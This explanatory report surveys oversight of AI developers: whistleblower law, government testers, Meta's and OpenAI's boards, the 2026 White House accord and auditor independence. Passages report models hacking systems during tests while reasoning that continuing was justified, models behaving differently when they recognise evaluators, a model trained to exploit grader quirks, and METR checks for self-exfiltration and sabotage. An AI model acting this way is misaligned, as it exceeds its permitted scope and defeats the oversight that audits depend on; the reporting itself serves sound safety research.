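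The act doesn't protect everyone who might see a problem. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, by Winshell, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The act covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a dangerous result while working on something else may not be covered. California's general labour law protects workers who report lawbreaking, but that helps less when the conduct is alarming yet legal, as the summer's incidents may have been. The act also doesn't cover contractors such as Irregular's staff, who were well placed to know about two companies' incidents.

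European whistleblower protection is broader. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. The AI Office has run a secure reporting channel since November 2025. The directive still covers only breaches of EU law, so it helps someone who reports a hidden incident more than someone who thinks a lawful model is too dangerous.

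### What government testers may examine

AISI can look more closely at leading models than almost any other outsider. As a "trusted testing partner", it can have a developer switch off its filters against hacking to find out what the model can do without them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does similar work. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

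Developers give outside testers access to their models voluntarily. Testers can warn the company, ministers or the public that a model is dangerous, but the company still decides whether to release it. Testers also examine only the models they receive, so they can't rule out that the company has a stronger one it hasn't mentioned.

Developers, however, can stop the tests. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to accept conditions including no internet access by default, a check that each task is solvable, clear limits in the instructions, and real-time monitoring that can end a run.

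These are sensible conditions. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and had no monitoring designed for use during the test, and it admitted that it had been too slow to rethink this setup as models improved. Some of its tasks also contained errors that made them look impossible. Government testers can make dangerous mistakes, and a developer has good reason to object to them. But a company that can set the conditions of a review, or pause it, has authority over the reviewer. Parliament or Congress could give testers a right of access and write the safety conditions into law, so that a developer could insist on careful testing but not refuse it.

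Anthropic voluntarily gave METR generous access to review its incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, whom Anthropic allows to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. Because this access is voluntary, a company with more to hide could decide not to grant it.

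### Reasons for withholding, and replies

Companies have the usual reasons for keeping incidents and unreleased models secret, since publication would help attackers and competitors. A full account of an incident can also expose the victims. Anthropic released a lightly redacted transcript of one incident but withheld others to protect the affected organisations.

Speed can also make disclosure less accurate. In July Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. By September, after closer study, it believed that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic might have got the explanation right the first time if it had waited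 until September to publish, but Irregular's other clients would also have had to wait. A mistaken explanation that the company itself corrects does little harm by comparison.

Confidential reporting to a regulator, the approach of both SB 53 and the AI Act, meets most of these objections. It may also make companies more candid, because they can admit a mistake without making it public. But an office that holds secrets from every leading developer will attract spies, so its security has to be very good.

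A developer may also fear that the government will use an incident report against it, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives some reason for that fear. An official who wants to exclude a company could use its report of a model's misbehaviour as the justification. SB 53 expressly allows California to pass reports to the federal government, so the risk is more than theoretical. Legislators could reduce it by keeping the office that receives incident reports separate from the agencies that buy AI, and by restricting what those agencies may do with the reports.

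Confidentiality can also keep other developers from learning that they should check for similar problems. In the summer's incidents, Anthropic checked its records because OpenAI's account was public. If OpenAI had sent that account only to OES, Anthropic would have had no reason to look, because SB 53 does not list other developers as recipients. The yearly report could reach them many months too late to help. A regulator could warn every developer within days that a certain kind of test had failed, while keeping the company's name and other details secret.

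## Oversight boards set up by companies: Meta and OpenAI

A board set up by a company could in theory learn more than a state regulator and act sooner. The boards at Meta and OpenAI have had opposite weaknesses. Meta's Oversight Board consists of outsiders, but Meta has to follow its decisions only on individual posts. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but he was back within five days.

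### How Meta's Oversight Board works

By 2018, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) faced privacy scandals and allegations of involvement in human rights abuses and electoral interference, as the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, recall in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wanted a kind of supreme court for disputes about content. The Board began accepting cases in October 2020.

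In 2019, Meta put $130 million into an independent trust that pays for the Board's work, and it added $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. But it remains the only contributor, as the founding member points out in the Just Security essay, so the Board will need Meta to give more when the money runs out.

Meta selected the first four co-chairs and chose the other founding members with them. The Board now recruits its own members and had 21 in early 2026. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for voting a particular way on a case.

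A case goes through these steps:

1. A user objects to Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, and appeals to Meta.
2. If Meta stands by its decision, the user can appeal to the Board. Meta can also refer cases itself.
3. The Board picks a few cases that raise wider questions, and judges them by Meta's own rules and by international human rights law.
4. Meta must carry out the ruling on that post unless doing so would break the law.
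5. The Board can add recommendations about Meta's policies. Meta has to answer them publicly but may refuse.

The Oversight Board's rulings change outcomes. In September 2026, for instance, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician, which the Board considered hate speech against refugees (*AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). But the Board has issued only a little over 200 decisions, while Meta told the Board in 2022 that it tried to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day. Even at 99 percent accuracy, Meta would make a million mistakes a day. The Board can affect most users only through its recommendations, which Meta is free to reject.

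### Cross-check

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and referred the case to the Board. In May the Board agreed that Facebook had been right to act, but it rejected the "indeterminate and standardless penalty of indefinite suspension" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Taking Stock of Facebook vs Trump*). Facebook had six months to decide on a proper penalty and chose a two-year suspension.

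During the case, the Board asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through ordinary moderation. Facebook mentioned "cross-check" only after that question. The programme gave posts by certain prominent users extra review before any removal. The Board recommended that Facebook explain the programme to the public and publish its error rates. Facebook declined to publish the rates and wrote in June that cross-check applied to "a small number of decisions".

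In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published details from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. Cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Facebook had exempted some from enforcement altogether, and for others the extra review often came late or never. A confidential internal review in 2019 had concluded, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." In one case that year, a footballer posted nude images of a woman without her consent, and the posts drew about 56 million views before Facebook removed them.

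The phrase "a small number of decisions" may have been true as a share of everything Facebook moderates, but the Board could not tell from it how large the programme was. The Board could not check the claim because it could question the company but not search its files. The Dutch data protection regulator was in a similar position in 2017, when it relied on the tax authority's wrong answer about nationality, although it could later send inspectors.

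In October 2021 the Board said publicly that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming" and that leaving cross-check out of the Trump referral was unacceptable. Facebook conceded that it should not have said cross-check applied to only "a small number of decisions". It agreed to share internal documents and asked the Board for an advisory opinion on the programme.

The Board published the opinion in December 2022. It found that Meta had designed cross-check mainly to serve its business interests, and that posts from protected users stayed up for more than five days on average while awaiting a decision. The Board accepted Meta's best argument for the programme, that wrongly silencing a journalist or a head of government does unusual harm. It therefore asked Meta to separate users who need protection for human rights reasons from those protected for business reasons. Of the Board's 32 recommendations,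 Meta accepted 11 in full and 15 in part, promised to consider one and rejected five. It refused to mark the protected accounts publicly.

The Board learned the programme's scale only because of a whistleblower. It then obtained documents and specific commitments from Meta that press coverage alone might not have secured.

### The policy changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, corrections that users write and rate. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, for example by allowing users to call gay or transgender people mentally ill, and stopped using automated systems to search for less serious violations.

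Meta had asked the Board for an advisory opinion on cross-check, but it did not ask for one before announcing these changes, and the Board's charter did not oblige it to. The Board initially welcomed a new approach to fact-checking. In April 2025, in its first rulings on the new rules, it complained that Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without any public information on whether the company had assessed the effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to make such an assessment but could not suspend the changes in the meantime, because only its decisions about posts are binding.

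The Board has had more chance to comment on the expansion of Community Notes abroad. In September 2026 Meta planned to test them in 16 Latin American countries, the German financial news site FinanzNachrichten (2026) reported. The Board saw benefits for free expression but warned against dropping independent fact-checks, according to the same report, though Meta can still ignore the warning.

A month later, the Oversight Board's co-chairs issued a statement on Meta's handling of elections and of an Instagram account belonging to "No Kings", a protest movement against Trump. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for removing content, while critics suspected suppression. A glitch and a deliberate removal can look identical from outside, and to tell them apart the Board has to request internal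 records from Meta.

### What the recommendations have achieved

Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by December 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). By the Board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent in whole or in part, two Board members write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026).

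That figure deserves some caution because the Board is counting its own successes, and a partial adoption can leave out the most important part of a recommendation. By this measure, Meta adopted 81 percent of the recommendations on cross-check, but it adopted only 34 percent in full, and the public still can't see which accounts cross-check protects. A board that wants a good record also has some reason to ask for things the company will accept. A paper summarised in The Living Library's *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term* is harsher, calling the result "a tremendous missed opportunity".

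Still, some of the changes are real. In one of the Board's first cases, Instagram's software had removed a Brazilian woman's breast cancer awareness post as nudity. The Board recommended better detection of such posts, and Meta improved its software, though nobody could have forced it to. In one month of 2023, the improved software sent about 2,500 posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically.

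One plausible explanation is that when Meta refuses a request, it has to do so publicly and give reasons, which is embarrassing if the request is sensible and inexpensive. The events of January 2025 suggest that this pressure is much weaker when a request would cost a lot of money or conflict with the chief executive's political strategy.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had far more legal power than Meta's Oversight Board. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could appoint and dismiss its chief executive. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and the company warned investors that the mission came before their profits. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

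Three of the six directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted Altman out. Their statement said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board's ability to do its job. The board was complaining of unequal information, but it gave no examples.

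Toner gave some examples in 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given the directors inaccurate information about safety procedures. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, using a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

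The reversal went as follows:

- Friday 17 November: The board announced the dismissal, having told Microsoft only shortly before. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company.
- The weekend: Investors and senior staff pressed the board to take Altman back. The talks failed, and on Sunday night the board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research group and said it had room for their colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too.
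- Late on Tuesday 21 November: OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

No court had ruled that the directors lacked the authority to dismiss Altman, but they controlled a legal entity, and most of what made it valuable could leave. The staff could resign. Microsoft supplied the computing power and held a licence to OpenAI's technology. Many employees also owned a stake in the company and were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued it at roughly $86 billion.

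The directors could have held out and let the company collapse, which their duty to the mission arguably allowed. But then the same people would probably have built much the same systems at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. A threat to quit works especially well against a board whose purpose is to keep a technology under control, because staff who leave can rebuild the technology outside the board's authority.

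The directors also weakened their position by preparing neither the employees nor Microsoft, and by keeping their evidence to themselves. They may have had good reasons for withholding it, including legal risk and the wish to protect colleagues who had spoken in confidence. But employees then had to choose between a leader they knew and a board that had given them a one-sentence accusation.

The employees and investors can reasonably be defended for holding the directors to account. Four people who answered to almost nobody had put a large company at risk without explaining why. A 2024 review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. However, the new board chose and paid WilmerHale, and OpenAI published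 only a summary of the review. The employees and investors also had a large financial stake in Altman's return and had seen little of the evidence against him.

An essay on the legal site Lawfare argued that companies should shield their internal overseers from the profit motive and the normal hierarchy, with protections modelled on those of independent government agencies. Nobody had the power to dismiss OpenAI's directors, so protection from dismissal would not have helped them, but changing the incentives around them might have. The employees' threat to leave would have been weaker if they had owned no shares, or if Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from hiring them after a dispute with the board.

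### The 2025 restructuring and the safety committee

OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025. According to *AI Alignment Is a Governance Problem*, the nonprofit became a foundation with the sole power to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors. On safety and security matters, those directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests. The essay argues that this will probably not be enough, because only the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce the arrangement, and OpenAI and its investors have strong incentives to override a judgment about safety. The new duty also binds only directors, so employees, investors and Microsoft remain free to apply the kind of pressure that was decisive in 2023.

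The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can impose safety measures on the company, up to halting a model's release. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He had left by September, when the company gave it authority to delay releases and called it independent, according to The Verge's *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board that can stop its model releases*. Heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned that description, since every member also sat on OpenAI's board. Under the new structure, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but attends the company's board only as an observer. Almost all the foundation's other directors sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect.

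The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, according to Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. OpenAI does not publish the committee's decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether it approves everything or quietly forces important changes. By September 2026 Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer a question from the news site TechCrunch about his views. Secrecy may encourage frank discussion, but a short notice that the committee had delayed a model or approved it with conditions would reveal very little.

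A veto over releases also comes too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face hack, because one of the two models involved had not yet been released. The committee could impose safety measures earlier, but only if somebody notices the problem and reports it.

Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, helped invent one of the main methods of training language models and can judge technical evidence for himself. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He writes that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is a good standard, but his own committee will find it hard to meet while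 its decisions stay private.

Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and its members need employees who are willing to contradict those leaders in order to check what they say. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation. In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to the committee and two other internal bodies, warning that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak up and to work with outside experts. The letter gives only their side and acknowledges that other versions of events were circulating. A company may have good grounds to dismiss staff who break its confidentiality rules. The committee still has its own reason to find out what happened, because frightened employees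 would leave it dependent on the executives it oversees. The board's 2023 case against Altman relied heavily on what insiders had told it.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave a similar power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees now hold a majority on the company's board. Yoshino and Lemos call the trust "genuinely innovative" but object that its governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders can override it under terms that are poorly understood. The trust has not publicly faced anything like OpenAI's crisis, so its strength is largely unknown. A smaller test came in February 2026, when Anthropic largely dropped its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safety measures. Its chief scientist said such unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The trust can replace directors,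 but that would be a drastic way to defend one clause of a company policy.

| | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Outsiders whom the Board recruits | Directors of the foundation | Trustees with one-year terms |
| Main power | Overruling Meta on individual posts | Halting a model's release | Appointing most of the company's directors |
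| What the public sees | Reasoned rulings and Meta's replies | No decisions | Not even the governing agreement |
| How others can get round it | Meta can reject recommendations or stop adding money | Staff and investors can threaten to leave | Shareholders can override it |

### Binding a company in advance

*Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026) draws on Suzanne Nossel's experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A company can likewise bind itself before the temptation arises. Nossel had already criticised Anthropic for failing to do this in its "constitution", an 80-page statement of the values it wants its model Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* describes the document as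 "about vibes, not rights". As Yoshino and Lemos summarise it, Nossel objects that nothing enforces the constitution and that it gives Claude's users no rights.

Yoshino and Lemos turn the Board's experience into a more detailed design for AI companies:

- The company provides funding that it cannot revoke.
- Members serve fixed, staggered terms and lose their seats only for misconduct or a similar cause.
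- They judge the company by standards that it cannot change whenever they become inconvenient, such as human rights law.
- They publish their decisions with reasons.
- The company has to obey some decisions and respond publicly to the rest.

The Just Security essay adds that the overseers should be able to act before harm occurs, and that an industry-wide fund could pay for them. The essay also proposes letting the Board present its annual report directly to Meta's directors.

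Yoshino and Lemos are members of the Board, so it isn't surprising that they recommend something like it, but most of their conditions are sensible, and several would correct faults in the Board itself. Their list has one serious omission, a right to inspect the company's records. Without that right, a board could meet every condition and still learn about another program like cross-check from a newspaper. The omission matters more for AI, because users can see that Meta has removed a post, but nobody outside a developer can see what an unreleased model has done. A rival proposal in Lawfare, for a court-like body that hears cases when users flag a chatbot's answers, has the same limitation.

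An obvious objection to these boards is that the companies that created them can ignore or underfund them. Meta's record partly supports this. It has obeyed the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it bypassed the Board when it made its largest policy change in years. Irrevocable funding only delays the Board's need to ask for more money. OpenAI's experience is more worrying because its directors had real power and lost their seats after using it.

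These bodies still have some use, since Meta would probably have kept more of cross-check without its Board. But most of these companies have nobody who can hold them to their commitments if they change their minds. OpenAI comes closest, because two attorneys general can enforce the terms of its restructuring. A legislature could go further and give a company's overseers a legal right to records and several years of guaranteed funding. Without protections like these, a company can abandon its overseers when they become expensive, including the board committees that AI companies promised the White House in September 2026.

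## Auditors hired by the companies they audit: the White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, President Trump had lunch with a group of technology executives, six of whom signed a promise to set up independent board committees and bring in outside auditors. The two-page document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) names the signatories: Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Trump also signed, but Microsoft and Amazon did not.

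### Four promises and no penalty

Each company undertook to do four things:

1. Run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls should also keep models from hacking other systems "in unintended ways".
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that problems get fixed.
3. Partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls work.
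4. Set up an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports of the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). No one can fine a company for ignoring the accord, so in Becker's terms the only punishment is bad publicity.

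Trump expects self-interest to keep AI companies careful. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake", he told reporters, adding that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A company that causes a visible disaster would suffer for it. But rivals can't see each other's unreleased models any better than the public can, so they are poorly placed to police what happens before a disaster.

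The promises might still gain some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception. It could try the same with a company that publicly promised an independent audit and then bought a sham one, though deception would be harder to prove if the promise was vague. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

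On the day of the signing, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews mandatory, so for now the accord takes the place of a federal law. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood with Trump and the executives, called the accord a set of voluntary commitments. He said that technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI and that consensus on new ones was "elusive".

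### The December deadlines

The promises had no dates for two months. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines, which the administration published that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

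The dates help, because on 1 January anyone can ask a company for the name of its auditor. But a company that has hired an auditor has not yet been audited, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The sequence is also awkward, because the auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check.

Nobody has specified who chooses and pays the auditor. Each company is to "hire" one, which suggests that the company does both. If so, the audit is not an independent review, even if the accord calls it one. The published commitments also don't specify what records the auditor may see, whom it may question, or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. A company could meet its deadline with a two-week review that only the board committee reads.

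Auditors are also asked to assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A control can therefore pass the audit even if it is inadequate. For example, an auditor could find that a developer reviews a sample of test transcripts exactly as planned, but Anthropic was reviewing a sample before July 2026 and missed its own models' hacks.

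The board committee is supposed to add independence, but directors depend on whoever can replace them. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so members of an independent committee there would keep their seats only as long as he allowed it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump said at the signing that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC; Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo calling the company a security risk.

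The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It then told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot fine anyone or demand a document.

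It has informal power, because the government buys a lot of AI and has shown that it will punish a supplier. Anthropic has a strong reason to keep Michael happy, and the other companies saw what happened to Anthropic. This may well make the accord more effective than its wording suggests. But fear of officials is a poor substitute for a rule, because officials can use that fear for purposes unrelated to safety and can spare their friends. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. There is no evidence that the donation bought leniency, but an overseer with statutory powers and published decisions would at least make favouritism easier to spot.

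According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. He knows this approach from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission. American stockbrokers answer to an industry-funded body that can fine them or expel them from the trade. The commission oversees that body and must approve its rules. An AI body without a government agency above it would be closer to a trade association.

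### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors who depend on their clients comes from Indian factories, where a second team can measure the pollution independently. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state. Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chose and paid. The regulator licensed the auditors and could strike them off for false reports, but plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost.

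The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240 carried on as before. For the first group, they changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
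- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these rechecks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the rechecks found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were writing down numbers that would pass. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings wrongly showed a plant to be within the limit.

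Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report compliance falsely, which lowers the rate from 29 percent to roughly 6. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they became more truthful at the plants where the pool paid them but kept misreporting at the plants that paid them directly. Their honesty therefore depended heavily on who paid them, so replacing bad auditors with good ones would probably have achieved less than changing the rules.

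The plants also cut their pollution. By the end of the experiment, emissions in the first group were 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the second, a modest reduction. Most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The researchers introduced the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much random assignment would achieve without the rechecks, or how much central payment would achieve without either. Gujarat's regulator later made random assignment part of its regular scheme.

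### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor who hopes for next year's contract has the same reason to go easy on the client as the auditors in Gujarat had. That reason may be even stronger for the AI auditor, because there are only a handful of leading developers and losing one could cost a specialist firm much of its business. Developers can also withhold access to unreleased models. Evaluators need that access to stay relevant, so even one that charges nothing may soften a report to keep it.

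Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had enough licensed firms to spread over hundreds of plants, whereas few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. If three auditors serve six developers, each will audit the same clients repeatedly, even if assigned at random. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Auditors building such a team have to compete with the developers for staff.

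Rechecking an audit requires something to measure. In Gujarat, a second engineer could put a probe in the same chimney, read the concentration and compare it with a legal limit. AI has no agreed unit of danger and no agreed limit. If two teams test the same model and disagree, one may be lying, or they may have worded their prompts differently. Standards for some products are being developed. An American accountants' institute and a certification company recently began offering a joint assessment of AI agents with quarterly retests, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a promising step. But a certificate for a customer service agent is little help in judging an unreleased model that can hack.

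Gujarat's plants cut their emissions because a regulator read the audits and could close a plant. Under the accord, the reports go to the company's own board. Truthful audits might still change what a board does, but the Gujarat experiment gives no evidence on audits without a regulator to act on them.

Payment is the easiest part to copy. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could choose the auditors. Finance has a weaker arrangement, in which companies still pay for their own audits. In 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor also earned millions advising it, Congress gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. It also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect auditors' work. The accord has an equivalent of the committee, but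 not of the ban or the inspection board.

### What an auditor can find out at each level of access

With queries alone, an auditor sends a model prompts and reads the answers, as any customer could. This is enough to prove that the model can do something dangerous, since one success settles the matter. It is a poor way to prove that the model won't do something rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction q of cases, independently each time, the chance that n tests all look fine is

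(1 − q)ⁿ

If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 cases, an auditor who runs 3,000 tests has about a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of seeing nothing wrong.

The model may also behave better during a test. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that leading models act differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. According to Krywko, the team kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it doesn't expect a test. Steinhardt is doubtful, because random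 samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen.

Auditors can run stronger tests if they have access to a model's internals, meaning its weights and the calculations it performs with them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain that an auditor with the weights can search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. The auditor can also retrain a copy to remove the safeguards, as a thief might, and see what the model does without them. Sometimes auditors can find information in the internal calculations that is missing from the written answer. They can't yet fully explain a model's behaviour from these calculations, so a clean result doesn't prove that the model is safe. Developers reasonably worry about theft of the weights, but auditors can work on the company's own machines without taking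 a copy away.

Auditors can use training records to settle questions that they cannot settle reliably by examining the finished model. The records show whether the developer trained the model on the questions in a safety test, which would make a good score meaningless, and whether training discouraged it from writing down bad intentions. Logs of computing power are the best available check on whether the company has presented all its models. If its chips were busy for two months and no model on its list accounts for the work, the auditor can ask what the chips were used for.

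Records only help an auditor who has the tools to search them. Anthropic's first search in July covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. If each incident was a single run, an auditor who read 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 2 percent chance of finding an incident.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much the level of access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, including by indulging quirks it had learned to attribute to them, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Four teams then tried to find the fault without being told what it was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. With only one team in that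 position, bad luck might explain the failure, but the result is what one would expect from such limited access. The method could also supply part of what AI audits lack compared with those in Gujarat, because a body that planted faults in test models could grade auditors against a known answer.

Staff interviews can reveal what employees warned about and who overruled them. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack. Company emails showed executives calling for faster model testing, according to Duball's summary. An auditor who tested only the model would not have learned this. Chiodo thinks access to people matters most, because giving an auditor a million documents has "exactly the same effect" as giving them nothing. But employees have to feel safe talking to auditors, and OpenAI's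 dismissal of METR's technical contact in October probably did not reassure them.

### What METR could not check

Outside reviewers have already published reports on leading models, and one report shows where an audit under the accord could fall short. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR (2025) examined whether GPT-5, released in August 2025, could cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, by copying itself and escaping control, or by sabotaging its developer. METR thought all three unlikely. OpenAI gave METR more access than usual, letting it read the model's reasoning and answering a list of questions about how the model was trained.

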